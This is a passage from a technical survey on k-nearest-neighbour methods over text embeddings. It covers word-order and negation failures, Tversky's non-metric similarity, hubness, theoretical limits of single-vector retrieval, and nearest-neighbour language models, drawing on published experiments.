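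Sentiment depends less on vocabulary than topic does, and both raw distances, compression and shared words, do poorly on it. Opitz tested them on tweets, half positive and half negative, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With 1,000 labelled tweets per class, 1-NN was right 55.9 per cent of the time with compression and 59.7 per cent with shared words. The trained linear classifier reached 69.2 per cent. Jiang and colleagues had warned that compressors capture only similarity of spelling, and advised using their method only for topics.

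### Pairs with the same words in a different order

Ordinary text collections rarely show how badly word overlap can fail. Quora Question Pairs contains about 400,000 pairs of questions, labelled by whether they ask the same thing. In only about 1,000 pairs do both questions use exactly the same words the same number of times, and 80 per cent of those are paraphrases. Training on this collection therefore does little to teach a model that word order matters.

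Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a data set to fill this gap. The name stands for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling, and the construction had four steps:

1. Label each word or phrase of a real sentence by its type, such as adjective or location. This turns the sentence into a template with slots.
2. Refill the slots with the same words in a different order, and keep the version that a language model rates as most natural. "Flights from New York to Florida" can become "flights from Florida to New York".
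3. For the Wikipedia sentences, create further pairs by translating a sentence into German and back, which keeps most of the words but often changes their order.
4. Ask five people whether the two sentences in each pair mean the same, and keep the pairs on which at least four agree.

Swapping words changed the meaning in 67 per cent of the Quora pairs and 88 per cent of the Wikipedia pairs, while translation preserved it about 95 per cent of the time. Combining the two methods split the Wikipedia pairs fairly evenly between those with the same meaning and those with different meanings. The full data set has 108,463 pairs.

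Zhang and colleagues first trained several models on the ordinary Quora pairs, then added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data. The table shows the accuracy of four of these models in per cent.

| Model | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS, before training on PAWS pairs | PAWS, after training on PAWS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and adjacent word pairs | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| Recurrent network that encodes each sentence separately | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
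| Network that matches words across the pair but ignores their order | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| BERT, reading both sentences together | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

About 31 per cent of the Quora-based PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered yes would score about 31 per cent, and one that always answered no would score about 69 per cent. Before training on PAWS pairs, all four models almost always answered yes. After training, only BERT scored higher than a model that always answered no.

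The word-count model could hardly improve, because it labels two sentences as paraphrases when the cosine similarity of their word counts is above 0.5. Sentences with the same words have nearly identical counts whatever they mean. On the larger Wikipedia set, where 44 per cent of the pairs are paraphrases, the model scored 55.8 per cent, the same as labelling every pair as not a paraphrase. The recurrent network reached 71.1 per cent and BERT 90.4 per cent.

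The recurrent network is the closest of these models to k-NN on embeddings, because it turns each sentence into a vector separately and then compares the vectors. Its result on Wikipedia shows that vectors computed this way can record some word order. BERT does better partly because it is a larger network with more pretraining, but also because it processes the two sentences together, which k-NN on stored vectors cannot do.

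### Nearest neighbours on sentence embeddings

Sentence encoders improve k-NN considerably on ordinary classification tasks. Jiang and colleagues ran k-NN on embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained to compare sentences, and scored 77.8 per cent on 20News and 71.9 on Ohsumed. Opitz scored 61.9 and 38.5 with 1-NN on shared words. If the embedding scores also benefited from the tie rule, the true gains are smaller. But the rule had raised the compression scores above 1-NN by only 8 points on 20News and 12 on Ohsumed, so about half of the 16-point gain on 20News and most of the 33-point gain on Ohsumed would probably remain. On R8, where shared words already scored 93.0, the embeddings scored 94.7.

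Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, ran 1-NN on a wider range of tasks. They used embeddings from SimCSE, a general encoder trained contrastively on pairs of slightly different encodings of the same sentence, and from a language model fine-tuned on each task. The last column gives the fine-tuned model's own accuracy, and all figures are percentages.

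| Task | Guessing | 1-NN, general embedding | 1-NN, task-trained embedding | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News: topic | 25.7 | 89.8 | 93.8 | 95.5 |
| SST-2: sentiment of film-review sentences | 48.9 | 78.9 | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| IMDb: sentiment of whole film reviews | 50.2 | 72.8 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| MRPC: whether two news sentences are paraphrases | 56.5 | 62.7 | 88.4 | 92.1 |
| MNLI: whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 33.2 | 45.9 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
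| WinoGrande: which of two options fills a blank | 49.6 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 78.4 |

With the general embedding, 1-NN does well on topics, fairly well on sentiment and poorly on the relation between two sentences. An example from MNLI shows why. The first sentence of one test item describes courtship dances between a man and a woman, and the second says there are equal numbers of male and female dancers. Its nearest neighbour under the general embedding is about dances in Kerala, where men play both male and female parts. Under the task-trained embedding, its nearest neighbour has a first sentence about hotels with tropical gardens and a second saying they all have heated indoor pools. In both the courtship and hotel items, the second sentence adds something that the first leaves open. The task-trained embedding groups items by this relation, largely regardless of subject. On average, an MNLI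 item shares 34 per cent of its words with its nearest neighbour under the general embedding and 12 per cent under the task-trained one.

WinoGrande is the exception. Even on task-trained embeddings, 1-NN does no better than guessing, although the fine-tuned model is right 78 per cent of the time. This may be because the label records only whether the first or second option is correct, and similar sentences can list the options in either order.

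### Word order in current embeddings

An encoder can score well on ordinary benchmarks by recognising subject matter, so a good score does not show that it records word order. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) tested whether encoders record word order, using English sentence pairs from PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS. Deng selected the pairs so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had the same average word overlap. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair gets a higher similarity than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

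| Method of comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, most dedicated sentence encoders | 0.55–0.65 |
| Cosine similarity, best of 19 sentence encoders | 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity, vectors from Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 | 0.53–0.61 |
| Small neural network on the two vectors, trained on 49,000 pairs | 0.72–0.75 |
| Cosine similarity, three encoders fine-tuned on PAWS pairs | 0.87–0.93 |
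| Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 reading both sentences together | 0.90–0.96 |

The last row comes from a linear classifier trained on about 1,200 pairs, using the model's internal state after it has processed both sentences. When Deng replaced the second sentence with an unrelated one, the AUC fell to about 0.5, so the classifier depended on the relation between the two sentences. The result covers Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The largest could also answer the question directly, with an AUC of 0.99, even though the family dates from 2024. Current language models can therefore do the PAWS task, while cosine similarity between separately computed vectors remains close to guessing.

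Reading the sentences together is not enough. Two models trained to judge whether a passage answers a search query also read both texts at once, but they scored only 0.55 to 0.56. They had learned to judge relevance, and a sentence with its words swapped is still relevant to the same query.

The AUC may exaggerate the problem for k-NN, because it compares the similarities of unrelated pairs, whereas k-NN only compares distances from a single query. *Sentence Smith* (2025) uses triplet accuracy, which is closer to k-NN. It measures how often a sentence is more similar to its paraphrase than to an edited version with a different meaning. This is the accuracy of 1-NN when the paraphrase and the edited version are the stored examples.

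Deng also ran a test of this kind, with 2,222 stored sentences and queries that paraphrased some of them. For some queries, the store also held a version of the right sentence with its words swapped. On these queries, cosine similarity ranked the right sentence first only 46.8 per cent of the time, no better than choosing between the two at random. Having a language model read the query together with each of the ten closest candidates raised this to 83.1 per cent. Other queries had a swapped version in the store but no correct match. The cosine system could decline to answer when the best similarity was low, but it still answered 99 per cent of these queries.

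Pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what to whom are rare in ordinary text. In a similar test with Quora questions, where reworded duplicates usually keep the important words, cosine similarity ranked the right question first 86.2 per cent of the time. Word order therefore matters to k-NN mainly when the stored examples include sentences that differ from the query only in this way.

### Negation

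Negation is more common than swapped words, and it often has little effect on the embeddings from general encoders. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) says that similarity between general text embeddings is based mainly on topic. It adds that seven of the eight kinds of task in MTEB, a widely used embedding benchmark, depend on this similarity.

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, compared the effect of negation with that of a harmless change. They made one set of altered sentences by inserting "not" at random positions and another by inserting "a" or "the", or the equivalent words in Dutch. They plotted how similar each set was to the original sentences. If an encoder captures negation, the sentences with "not" should be less similar to the originals, and the two curves should barely overlap. An overlap of 0 means the curves are completely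 separate, and 1 means they are identical.

| Encoder | Short Dutch skill descriptions | Short English web sentences | English survey questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| FastText, which averages word vectors | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| GroNLP, a Dutch version of BERT | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| LaBSE, a multilingual encoder | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

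GroNLP separates sentences with an added "not" from those with an extra article almost perfectly in Dutch but not in English. FastText reverses the order on the Dutch phrases, rating the sentences with "not" as more similar to the original. A true paraphrase usually changes more words than adding an article does, so it would probably be even farther from the original, and 1-NN would choose the negated sentence.

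The overlap measures how well an encoder separates the two kinds of insertion, which does not require understanding negation. Weighted word counts do better than MPNet, although they cannot represent what "not" applies to. They probably score well because they give rare words more weight, and "not" is rarer than "the". Inserting words at random positions also produces ungrammatical sentences, some of which "not" does not clearly negate. The MPNet result needs confirmation. Many of its similarities fell close to −1 with both kinds of insertion, which is strange for an encoder that should place nearly identical sentences together, and an MPNet encoder was the best of those trained on English in Deng's test.

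Encoders that place text in the same space as images or sounds have a similar weakness. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, which matches images with captions. The query "no X" should be more similar to an image without X than to an image with X, but it was in only 11 per cent of pairs. Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had retrained to handle negation or the structure of captions scored between 9 and 19 per cent. The rankings for "a X" and "no X" were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94.

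Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, found that mentioning an absent sound makes audio search worse. They took accurate descriptions of sound clips and added a true statement that some other sound was absent. Across eight encoders, the share of queries for which the right clip came first fell from 34.1 to 26.1 per cent on one data set and from 16.1 to 14.4 on another.

### Missing or unused information

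An embedding may fail these tests because the encoder has discarded the relevant information, as word counts discard word order, or because the vector contains the information but cosine similarity gives it too little weight. In the second case, a different distance on the same vectors would help.

Alshehri and colleagues found evidence that CLIP's vectors contain some unused information about negation. They subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" for many objects, and the differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. Ranking images by this direction alone put images without the object first 70 per cent of the time. The text vector therefore records the negation, but the part that represents the object has a much larger effect on the similarity.

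An example with two coordinates shows how this happens. Suppose the first coordinate represents dogs and the second represents absence. The query "no dog" is (0.9, 0.4), a picture with a dog is (0.8, −0.2) and a picture without one is (0.2, 0.2). The query's inner product is 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64 with the first picture and 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 with the second, so the picture with a dog wrongly ranks first. If we multiply the query's second coordinate by five, the inner products become 0.32 and 0.58, and the picture without a dog ranks first.

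When Alshehri and colleagues strengthened the negation part of real CLIP queries in this way, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 12 to about 66 per cent. The correction did not work for queries of the form "neither A nor B", because the part of the vector that should express the exclusion pointed towards images containing the objects. They got much better results by handling negation outside the embedding, using CLIP to estimate the probability p that the object was present and then ranking images by 1 − p. This ordered 89 per cent of pairs correctly, but it requires another program to identify the object that the query negates.

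Kuan and Lee are more pessimistic about audio encoders. They subtracted a fifth of the negated sound's vector from the query's vector. This helped with multiple-choice questions but hardly improved search, and they concluded that the embedding itself is at fault. The two studies used different encoders and different corrections, so both conclusions may be right.

Even if adding "not" always moved a phrase's vector by the same amount in the same direction, that would not be enough for k-NN to classify sentiment. "Good" should be close to "not bad", and "bad" to "not good", but the four phrases would form a parallelogram with each of these pairs at opposite corners. The squares of a parallelogram's two diagonals add up to the same total as the squares of its four sides, so the diagonals cannot both be shorter than every side. This still holds after a linear change of coordinates, which gives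 another parallelogram or a flattened one, so no Mahalanobis distance can make both pairs nearest neighbours. The label is the parity of two features, whether the adjective is negative and whether "not" is present, and k-NN needs an encoder that has already combined them.

Deng examined the same question for word order. A linear classifier given the coordinate-by-coordinate products and differences of two sentence vectors had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.62 for most language models, little better than cosine similarity. For two dedicated encoders, it raised the AUC only from 0.588 to 0.607 and from 0.701 to 0.710. Reweighting the coordinates is therefore not enough, though this test does not cover every distance that combines different coordinates.

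Deng also gave a linear classifier the two vectors side by side, and it performed close to chance. This is weak evidence about what the vectors contain, because such a classifier adds a score for the first sentence to a score for the second. Suppose x matches x′ and y matches y′. The two matching pairs then have the same total score as the two mismatched pairs, (x, y′) and (y, x′), so the classifier cannot score both matching pairs above both mismatched ones, however good the vectors are.

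The nonlinear results are more informative. With 49,000 training pairs, a small network on the two vectors reached 0.72 to 0.75. A larger network that could compare the separately computed vectors of individual words reached 0.87 for one model and about 0.70 for the others. Some information about word order is therefore present, but extracting it takes a lot of training, and cosine similarity does not use it. Deng limits his claim to what trained classifiers can read from the vectors and does not say that the information is absent.

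*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) questions cosine similarity on other grounds. Nastase and Merlo represented each sentence in three ways: by the average of its word vectors, by the vector of a special marker placed before the sentence, and by the vector of one random word. In ELECTRA and DeBERTa, two of the four language models they tested, the average and the marker vector were almost perpendicular, yet they performed about equally well over 216 language tasks. In RoBERTa, all three vectors were close together but performed very differently. They conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of coordinates, which cosine similarity does not reflect.

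This evidence is weaker against k-NN than it first appears, because k-NN compares different sentences encoded in the same way, never two encodings of one sentence. Rotating a whole set of vectors can make each one perpendicular to its old position, but every sentence will still have the same nearest neighbours. Rotation cannot be the full explanation for ELECTRA, though, because a system trained to detect sentence structure from one kind of vector also worked on the others.

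If a fixed encoder's output contains the relevant information but gives it too little weight, a better distance can be learned from labels. *Semantic Distance Measurement based on Multi-Kernel Gaussian Processes* (Cheng, Xie et al., 2025) does this for fine-grained sentiment, where "very positive" and "slightly positive" texts use similar words. It learns a nonlinear similarity k(x, x′) from labelled texts, and the corresponding squared distance is k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′).

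The alternative is to retrain the encoder. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes MPNet with a contrastive loss to handle negation, and compares it with two earlier encoders trained on 50,000 triples and 80,000 pairs of sentences focused on negation. The three encoders that Deng fine-tuned on PAWS pairs passed the word-order test under plain cosine similarity, with each sentence's vector computed separately, but they became worse at other comparisons. Their AUC on Quora pairs matched for word overlap fell from 0.81–0.83 to 0.69–0.74. Their rank correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity, on a standard test, fell from almost 0.9 to about 0.6.

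## Whether similarity fits any single metric

Fine-tuning encoders to account for word order made them worse at other comparisons of meaning, so one distance may not suit every purpose. Psychologists had the same difficulty much earlier when representing people's similarity judgements as distances between points.

### Similarity as people judge it

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, tested whether people's similarity judgements have the properties of a metric, starting with symmetry. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. Two further groups of 77 students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the two groups seeing each pair in opposite orders. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round.

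Asymmetry also appeared in a task that did not ask people to judge similarity. Thirty-two people briefly saw two block letters, one of which they knew in advance, and judged whether the two were identical. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1 per cent of the time when the known letter contained all the lines of the other, as E contains F, and 12.4 per cent of the time when the roles were reversed. The difference is reliable but modest, and Tversky accepts that symmetry is a useful approximation in many settings.

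The case against the triangle inequality is weaker. In Tversky's example, Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba resembled Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. Suppose the three dissimilarities are 1, 1 and 5, which breaks the inequality because 5 is more than 1 + 1. Adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfies the inequality and keeps the same order. Tversky notes that this makes the inequality hard to refute using rankings alone.

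Similarity and difference are not always opposites. When asked which pair of countries was more similar, 67 per cent of one group of students chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When another group was asked which pair was more different, 70 per cent also chose the Germanys. The students knew more about the Germanys, so they could think of more shared features and more differences.

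### Matching features

Tversky proposed a formula that compares lists of features instead of positions in a space. If A and B are the features of items a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is. The three terms cover the features that a and b share, those that only a has and those that only b has. Their weights, θ, α and β, depend on the task. Tversky assumed that people attend more to the item they are asked about, so α is larger than β. Suppose a has three features, b has five, they share two, and each feature has a prominence of 1. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of a to b is 2 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.6, while that of b to a is 2 − 2.4 − 0.2 = −0.6.

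In a test of the formula, one group rated the similarity of 12 vehicles and another listed each vehicle's features. The ratings correlated at 0.72 with the numbers of shared and distinctive features, and at 0.87 when features counted for more if more people had listed them. *On the similarity of features*, however, argues that people identify features by judging similarity in the first place, so no list of features is independent of context.

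The formula is closer to a geometric model than it looks. If the prominence of separate features adds up, then f(A − B) = f(A) − f(A ∩ B), and the formula becomes

S(a, b) = (θ + α + β) f(A ∩ B) − α f(A) − β f(B).

The first term is symmetric, and each of the others depends on only one item. Defenders of geometric models made similar additions to distance. Carol Krumhansl's *Concerning the Applicability of Geometric Models to Similarity Data* (1978) added terms for how densely other items surround each of the two being compared. Robert Nosofsky's *Stimulus Bias, Asymmetric Similarity, and Classification* (1991) explained asymmetries as a symmetric similarity combined with a bias towards particular items.

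### What k-NN needs from a distance

k-NN only ranks the stored examples for each query, so a term that depends on the query alone, such as α f(A), cannot change the vote. A term that depends on the stored example can change the vote, but k-NN can use it like any other part of the score.

If no query is also a stored example, any set of rankings fits some metric. We can choose all the distances between 1 and 2, in whatever order each ranking requires, and the triangle inequality holds because any two distances add up to at least 2. Rankings can conflict only when the same items serve as both queries and stored examples. For example, if a is closer to b than to c, b is closer to c than to a, and c is closer to a than to b, no symmetric distance can reproduce all three rankings.

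Violating the metric axioms does more harm to fast search. Suppose a query is at distance 2 from a reference point and a stored example is at distance 10 from the same point. By the triangle inequality, the query and the example are at least 8 apart, so a search that has already found a neighbour at distance 3 can skip the example. Without the inequality, the skipped example might be the nearest. Adding a large constant to every distance restores the inequality, but the lower bounds are then too small to exclude anything. Proofs that cover the data with small balls also use the triangle inequality, to show that two inputs in the same ball are close.

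### Hubs

Geometry limits how many items can share a nearest neighbour. If two points in the plane both have p as their nearest neighbour, they are at least as far from each other as from p, so the angle between them at p is at least 60 degrees. So p can be the nearest neighbour of at most six points, or five if there are no ties.

In *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, Tversky, Rinott and Newman turned this into a test of geometric models. They counted how many points have each point as their nearest neighbour, and used the average of the squared counts as a measure of centrality. The counts always average 1. For a large random sample on a line, the average squared count is 1.5, and it rises towards 2 as dimensions are added.

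*Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Psychological Spaces* (Amos Tversky and Wesley Hutchinson, 1986) applied such a test to 100 sets of similarity data. Most data on perception, such as judgements of colours or sounds, stayed within the limit for random samples in Euclidean space, but many sets of data on concepts exceeded it. The largest discrepancies occurred when the items included a category name along with its members. If "fruit" is the closest item to each of 20 fruits, the average squared count is about 19, but points in a plane cannot exceed 5 if no distances are tied. A space of 20 dimensions can represent this pattern, with "fruit" at the centre and each fruit at distance 1 in its own perpendicular direction. The result is therefore evidence against low-dimensional Euclidean models but not against metrics in general.

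High-dimensional spaces also produce such popular neighbours even when the task gives no reason for them. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. These counts become more uneven as the intrinsic dimension grows. A few points, called hubs, are near neighbours of very many points, while others are near neighbours of almost none.

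Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. The squared distance from a query q to a stored example x is

‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2q·x.

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every query, so an example near the centre has an advantage with all of them. If the coordinates are independent and follow a bell curve, this term accounts for about a third of the variance in squared distance among the stored examples. For 10,000 points in a very large number of dimensions, with k = 10, a point whose squared distance from the centre is two standard deviations below average appears in about 90 neighbour lists by this calculation, compared with fewer than one for a point at the average distance.

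A hub with the wrong label therefore distorts many votes. Radovanović and colleagues reduced this effect by giving less weight to examples that are often neighbours of points with a different label. Scaling every vector to length 1 makes ‖x‖² constant, but hubs can still form if the vectors crowd around one direction, because examples near that direction have a high cosine similarity with most queries.

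*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes hidden documents, which cannot be the nearest neighbour of any query. This can happen when a system ranks by inner product without fixing the vectors' lengths. For example, a document whose vector lies halfway between two others always scores the average of their scores, so it can never score higher than both.

### One ranking for several tasks

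A more serious problem for k-NN is that the right ranking changes with the purpose of the comparison. Tversky asked people which of three schematic faces was most similar to a face with a neutral expression. The three always included the same frowning face and the same smiling face. When the third face was also smiling, 44 per cent chose the original frowning face and 42 per cent the original smiling one. When the third was frowning instead, the figures were 12 and 80 per cent. Tversky argued that people give more weight to features that divide the current set into groups. With two smiling faces present, people group the neutral and frowning faces together because neither smiles.

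A similar experiment asked which country was most similar to Austria.

| Third option | Sweden | Hungary | Third option's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49 | 36 | 15 |
| Norway | 14 | 60 | 26 |

Some of this change may be due to people choosing Norway instead of Sweden. If everyone had a fixed ranking, Sweden could lose at most the 26 per cent who chose Norway, leaving it with at least 23 per cent. It got 14 per cent, a shortfall of only about three people in a group of 35. The faces are better evidence against fixed rankings, because only 8 per cent chose the new frowning face. Fixed rankings would therefore have left the original one with at least 36 per cent, but it got 12.

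Geometric models can allow for such changes by weighting the dimensions differently in each task. In Nosofsky's generalized context model, from *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification–Categorization Relationship* (1986), people classify an item by its similarity to remembered examples, and similarity falls with a weighted distance such as

d(x, y) = Σ w_m |x_m − y_m|.

The weights w_m represent attention to each dimension m and depend on the categories people are learning.

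Fixed weights cannot replace this flexibility when examples are scarce. Suppose the query is a red square and the stored examples are a red circle and a blue square. The red circle has the right label if the task is to name the colour, and the blue square does if the task is to name the shape. Any fixed distance that ranks one example first makes 1-NN fail on the task that needs the other example. If the two tasks are equally common, even the canonical distortion measure, the best single distance on average, puts both examples at the same distance from the query, 1/2.

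Storing a red square as well would solve both tasks, so a fixed distance can succeed with enough data. But the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, as it can with irrelevant coordinates.

### How many rankings a fixed store can provide

Large search systems cannot re-encode every stored text for each request. They keep the stored vectors fixed and encode each request as a query vector, so different requests can produce different rankings. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many different sets of top results such a system can return.

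Suppose four documents a, b, c and d lie in that order around a circle, and a query can point in any direction. The two documents closest to the query are always next to each other on the circle, so a query can return a and b, b and c, c and d, or d and a, but never a and c or b and d. In three dimensions, placing the documents at the corners of a regular tetrahedron makes all six pairs possible.

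Weller and colleagues proved a general limit for vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. They require each of a query's k intended documents to score at least 2γ higher than every document outside those k, so that small errors do not change the results.

1. If queries u and u′ have different top-k sets, some document v is only in the first set and some document v′ is only in the second.
2. Query u scores v at least 2γ above v′, and u′ does the opposite. Adding the two inequalities gives (u − u′)·(v − v′) ≥ 4γ.
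3. The distance between v and v′ is at most 2, so u and u′ are at least 2γ apart.
4. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 1/γ)^d different top-k sets.

With γ = 0.1, Weller and colleagues give a minimum of 52 dimensions for returning every possible set of 10 from a million documents, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. However, Wang, Yin and colleagues show in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* that for large collections the score gap cannot exceed about 1/√k in any number of dimensions. No embedding can therefore achieve the gap of 0.2 that these figures require for sets of more than about 25, including the sets of 100 and 1,000.

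About 2k dimensions are enough to return every set of k out of n documents, however large n is, if any positive gap in score between the returned documents and the rest will do. Weller and colleagues acknowledge this in their revised version, but point out that the construction generally needs unlimited numerical precision. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a robust version, with a gap close to the largest possible, needs on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions, and that this many is also enough. The number needed therefore grows only slowly with the size of the collection.

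### Why embeddings fail a simple test

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, in which each document lists things that a fictional person likes and each query asks something like "Who likes Quokkas?" Two documents answer each query. The 1,000 queries cover nearly all possible pairs of 46 documents, and the full version adds almost 50,000 documents that answer none of the queries. The table gives recall, the percentage of the correct documents that appear in the results.

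| Method | 46 documents, top 2 | 50,000 documents, top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 embeddings | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemini embeddings | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| Promptriever embeddings | 54.3 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, several vectors per text | 83.5 | 54.8 |
| BM25, weighted word matching | 97.8 | 93.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every query correctly when given all 46 documents and the queries together. Word matching does well because the queries repeat words from the documents. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small collection with synonyms, the score of BM25, a word-matching method, fell by more than 89 per cent.

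Too few dimensions cannot explain these failures. Weller and colleagues solved the small version with 12-dimensional vectors by optimising each vector directly, whereas the embeddings in the table have 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that five dimensions are enough in principle. They attribute the failures to unfamiliar data and a mismatch between cosine similarity and the test's notion of relevance.

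The two groups disagree about whether training helps. Weller and colleagues trained an encoder on similar queries about other items, and recall in the top 10 reached only 2.8 per cent. S and colleagues split the test's own data at random into training and test parts, and recall in the top 10 rose from about 1 to about 40 per cent. Their training may have been closer to the test. After it, recall in the top 100 on MS MARCO, a standard search collection, fell by more than 40 per cent.

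Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured how much of the problem lies in the stored vectors. They kept these fixed and used the correct answers to search for the best vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 data sets, the vectors they found achieved recall of at least 95 per cent, while trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50 per cent on new queries. With hundreds of coordinates to adjust and only a few correct documents, such a search can succeed even if the stored vectors reflect relevance poorly. The result therefore shows that suitable query vectors exist, but not that an encoder could learn to find them.

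Wikum and colleagues also constructed a task in which finding the ideal query vectors is provably hard for some learners. Each coordinate of the ideal vector depends on the parity of certain words in the query. A small network can compute this vector, but a method that learns only from averages over the data needs exponentially many steps to do better than chance. As with ordinary parity, Gaussian elimination on individual examples solves the task quickly.

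Storing several vectors per text avoids some of these limits. Such a system typically matches each word of the query to the most similar word in the document and adds up the similarities. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, constructed tasks on which single vectors need exponentially many dimensions to rank every relevant document first, while multi-vector representations of moderate size are enough. The summed score is not a metric, since swapping the query and the document can change it. It resembles Tversky's formula with β = 0, because words that appear only in the document do not lower the score.

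## Working systems that decide by nearest neighbours

Several kinds of software run k-NN on learned vectors. Some language models use it to predict the next word, and some chatbots use it to decide whether an old answer fits a new question. Other systems use it to choose which language model should answer a query, or to make predictions from tables of data.

### Language models that look up similar contexts

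A language model predicts each word from the words before it, called the context. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added a k-NN vote to an existing model without training it further. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the model over a collection of text. For every word, store the vector the model computes for the context, together with the word that came next.
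2. To predict a new word, compute the vector of the current context and find the 1,024 closest stored vectors.
3. Give each neighbour's next word a weight proportional to exp(−d), where d is the squared Euclidean distance, and add up the weights for each word. This gives a probability p_kNN.
4. Mix it with the model's own probability: p = λ · p_kNN + (1 − λ) · p_LM.

The usual score is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the correct next word. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, with 103 million stored contexts, the vote lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, so the typical probability of the correct word rose from 5.4 to 6.2 per cent. The stored contexts came from the model's own training text, so the gain required no new data.

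The gain depended on which vectors were used to measure distance. On validation text, vectors from the best position inside the model's last layer lowered perplexity by 1.90, while vectors from the layer's output lowered it by 0.89. Mixing in a model that matches short runs of identical words, without learned vectors, lowered it by only about 0.2. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that learning which contexts are alike is easier than predicting the next word. A reader can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" have the same continuations without knowing any of the titles. The neighbours' vote helped most with names, facts and near-duplicate sentences.

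More stored text also helped. A model trained on 100 million words and word pieces reached a perplexity of 13.73 when it could look up contexts from 3 billion, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) tested whether the benefit came merely from averaging two models, and found that the neighbours' vote still helped when the average already included a second model.

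### Why recall improves and reasoning does not

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested whether lower perplexity leads to better answers. They added k-NN votes to three models with seven or eight billion weights, using either a general store of encyclopedia articles, news and reviews or a store of mathematics textbooks. The table shows the results for Llama 2. Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better for the other scores.

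| Test | Model alone | With general store | With mathematics store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 10.63 | 9.74 | 11.33 |
| Perplexity on mathematics textbooks | 7.90 | 8.75 | 7.23 |
| Sentiment of customer reviews | 74.55 | 76.95 | 73.70 |
| HotpotQA: questions that combine facts | 22.72 | 22.53 | 21.26 |
| ARC-Challenge: science questions | 41.81 | 38.31 | 41.04 |
| GSM8K: arithmetic word problems | 14.83 | 12.05 | 13.48 |

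Each store lowered perplexity on its own kind of text, but even the mathematics store made the model worse at arithmetic. The other two models changed less, and a few reasoning scores rose slightly. The models are small by current standards, so the comparison between columns matters more than the scores.

In one test question, someone owns three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and the task is to count the instruments. The model alone gave the correct answer, 11. With the vote it answered 10, because the neighbours included contexts such as the end of a scheduling problem, where the next word was also a number. Training on next-word prediction tends to place such contexts close together. But the correct number here is a sum, and as in modular addition, a small change to the input, such as one more flute, changes the label. A neighbour therefore helps only if its sum happens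 to be the same.

Neighbours can change the answer even when they have little weight in the mixture. Suppose the model gives 11 a probability of 0.5 and 10 a probability of 0.4, while the neighbours give them 0.1 and 0.6. With λ = 0.2, the mixture gives 11 a probability of 0.42 and 10 a probability of 0.44. In a problem with several steps, one such mistake can make all the later steps wrong. It barely affects perplexity, though, because perplexity averages over all words and only a few of them depend on the calculation.

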